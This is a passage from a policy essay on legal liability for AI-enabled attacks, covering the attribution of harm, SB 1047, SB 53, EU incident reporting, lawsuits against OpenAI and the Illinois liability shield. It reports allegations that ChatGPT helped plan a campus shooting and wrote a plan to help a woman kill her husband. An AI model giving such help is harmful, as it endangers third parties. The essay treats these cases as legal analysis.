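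But logs don't show what would have happened without the model. To judge that, a court would need the attacker's searches, books and conversations with other models. The case for causation is strong if the attacker spent a month failing with a search engine and then succeeded a day after receiving a correction from the model, but weak if the same correction was already in the attacker's notes. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no logs, because people run the model on their own computers.

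SB 1047 would have addressed part of this problem. In AGORA's copy of the bill, a developer had to take reasonable care to ensure, to the extent reasonably possible, that its model's actions, and critical harms resulting from them, could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to the model. The developer also had to keep its test results for as long as the model was available, plus five years. A court could then have compared what the company knew before the attack with what the model did for the attacker. The bill did not specify how to make harm attributable. A company might have kept logs or marked the model's output, but an attacker can remove the mark by copying the advice by hand.

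SB 53 has no equivalent duty and relies more on incident reports. A developer may have to decide whether its model materially contributed to the harm before anyone has investigated. New York reduces this problem by letting developers amend their reports. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the New York State Senate's copy of the RAISE amendment. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so victims can't use that law to get them, though a court might order a company to hand over its own copy.

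The EU's Code of Practice has a broader reporting trigger. Signatories must report when their model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to certain kinds of serious harm, or when they suspect with reasonable likelihood that it did. For a death, the first report is normally due within ten days after the company learns that its model was involved. One death is enough, and the help need not be expert-level or material. Regulators therefore get information before anyone has settled the cause, which is what an incident report should achieve. However, "indirectly" could include trivial help, such as translating an attacker's shopping list, so companies may send reports from which regulators learn very little.

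### Lawsuits over attacks

Plaintiffs have begun to test these rules in cases about shootings and an alleged murder plot, none of which involves a CBRN weapon. The largest group concerns the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The News International's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from Tumbler Ridge shooting victims* (2026) puts the total at 37 lawsuits. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), teachers, students and a principal who were at the school claim that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by telling the police. NPR reports that OpenAI denies the claims.

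For the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police, the plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI had a duty to warn and that a warning would probably have prevented the attack. They don't need to show that ChatGPT taught the shooter anything. Even with a complete log, they can't prove from it that a warning would have worked, because that depends on how the police would have responded roughly eight months before the shooting. If the police would have visited once and left, the failure to warn may have made no difference.

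Other cases are closer to the test case because the plaintiffs allege that the model helped with planning. Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reports a federal lawsuit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a complaint that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her kill him. In that complaint, ChatGPT is alleged to have contributed to both the motive and the method. Uplift trials measure only help with the method, because researchers give the participants a goal.

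These cases may clarify when a company has to warn the police and whether an attacker's crime breaks the chain of causation. They are less likely to clarify how much technical help counts as material, since a shooting requires far less specialized knowledge than a CBRN weapon.

### A shield for the largest harms

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would block many such claims when the harm is large enough. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield a developer from liability for a "critical harm" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before releasing the model. A critical harm means at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a frontier model through a CBRN weapon or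 certain autonomous conduct.

This would produce strange results. The attack in the test case killed or seriously injured 70 people, so it is not a critical harm, and the victims could sue for negligence. If the same carelessness had led to 110 casualties, the developer would be protected.

The bill would also reverse the usual arguments about causation, including those each side would make under SB 1047. To use the shield, a developer would have to claim that its model materially enabled the attack. The victims would reply that the model was a substantial factor in the attack but did not materially enable it. Being a substantial factor is enough for negligence in California and may be enough elsewhere.

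The case for a shield is that companies need to know what the law expects of them, and that fear of unlimited damages may keep useful models off the market. A conditional shield also rewards companies for publishing their precautions. But SB 3444 sets no minimum standard for those precautions, and to qualify for the shield, a company needs to have followed its protocol only until release. If the company then monitored its users carelessly, victims of a critical harm would still have to prove that it was reckless.

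Quartz (2026), citing Wired, reported that OpenAI supported the bill. In June, OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms in its proposal for a federal law. The positions are compatible if a shield with conditions isn't a blanket one. Khan points out that the proposal leaves open the important question of whether compliance protects a company completely or is only evidence that it took care. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the state Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22. Illinois enacted SB 315 instead that summer.

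### Using both approaches

The main argument for advance assessment is that nobody can undo a mass killing. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's proposal, which relies on disclosure and later liability without letting the government block a release. An advance duty can also apply before any attacker exists. Its weakness is that the developer has to predict what strangers will do, using tests that experts don't agree on, and is normally the first to judge its own product.

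Liability after harm is based on what happened instead of on predictions. It can compensate victims and cover models below the compute thresholds. Legislators don't have to guess in advance which precautions will work, because a court can examine the one that failed. But liability comes too late for the people killed, and a company may be unable to pay for the damage from a very large attack.

Victims could also cite an advance assessment in a later case to show that the danger was foreseeable. For example, Anthropic has written that Claude Mythos 5.1 "could meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Victims would still need the attacker's conversations with the model to prove that it had helped in a particular attack.

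As Ramakrishnan warned, the prospect of being sued discourages companies from investigating their own models. Legislators could reduce this problem by treating a thorough assessment as evidence of reasonable care, though not as a complete defence. They could also borrow from the EU directive and presume causation against a company that skipped a required test or destroyed relevant logs. An honest company would then be better off with a worrying result on file than with no result. For open-weight models, the presumption about logs would achieve little, so the law would have to rely more on testing before release.
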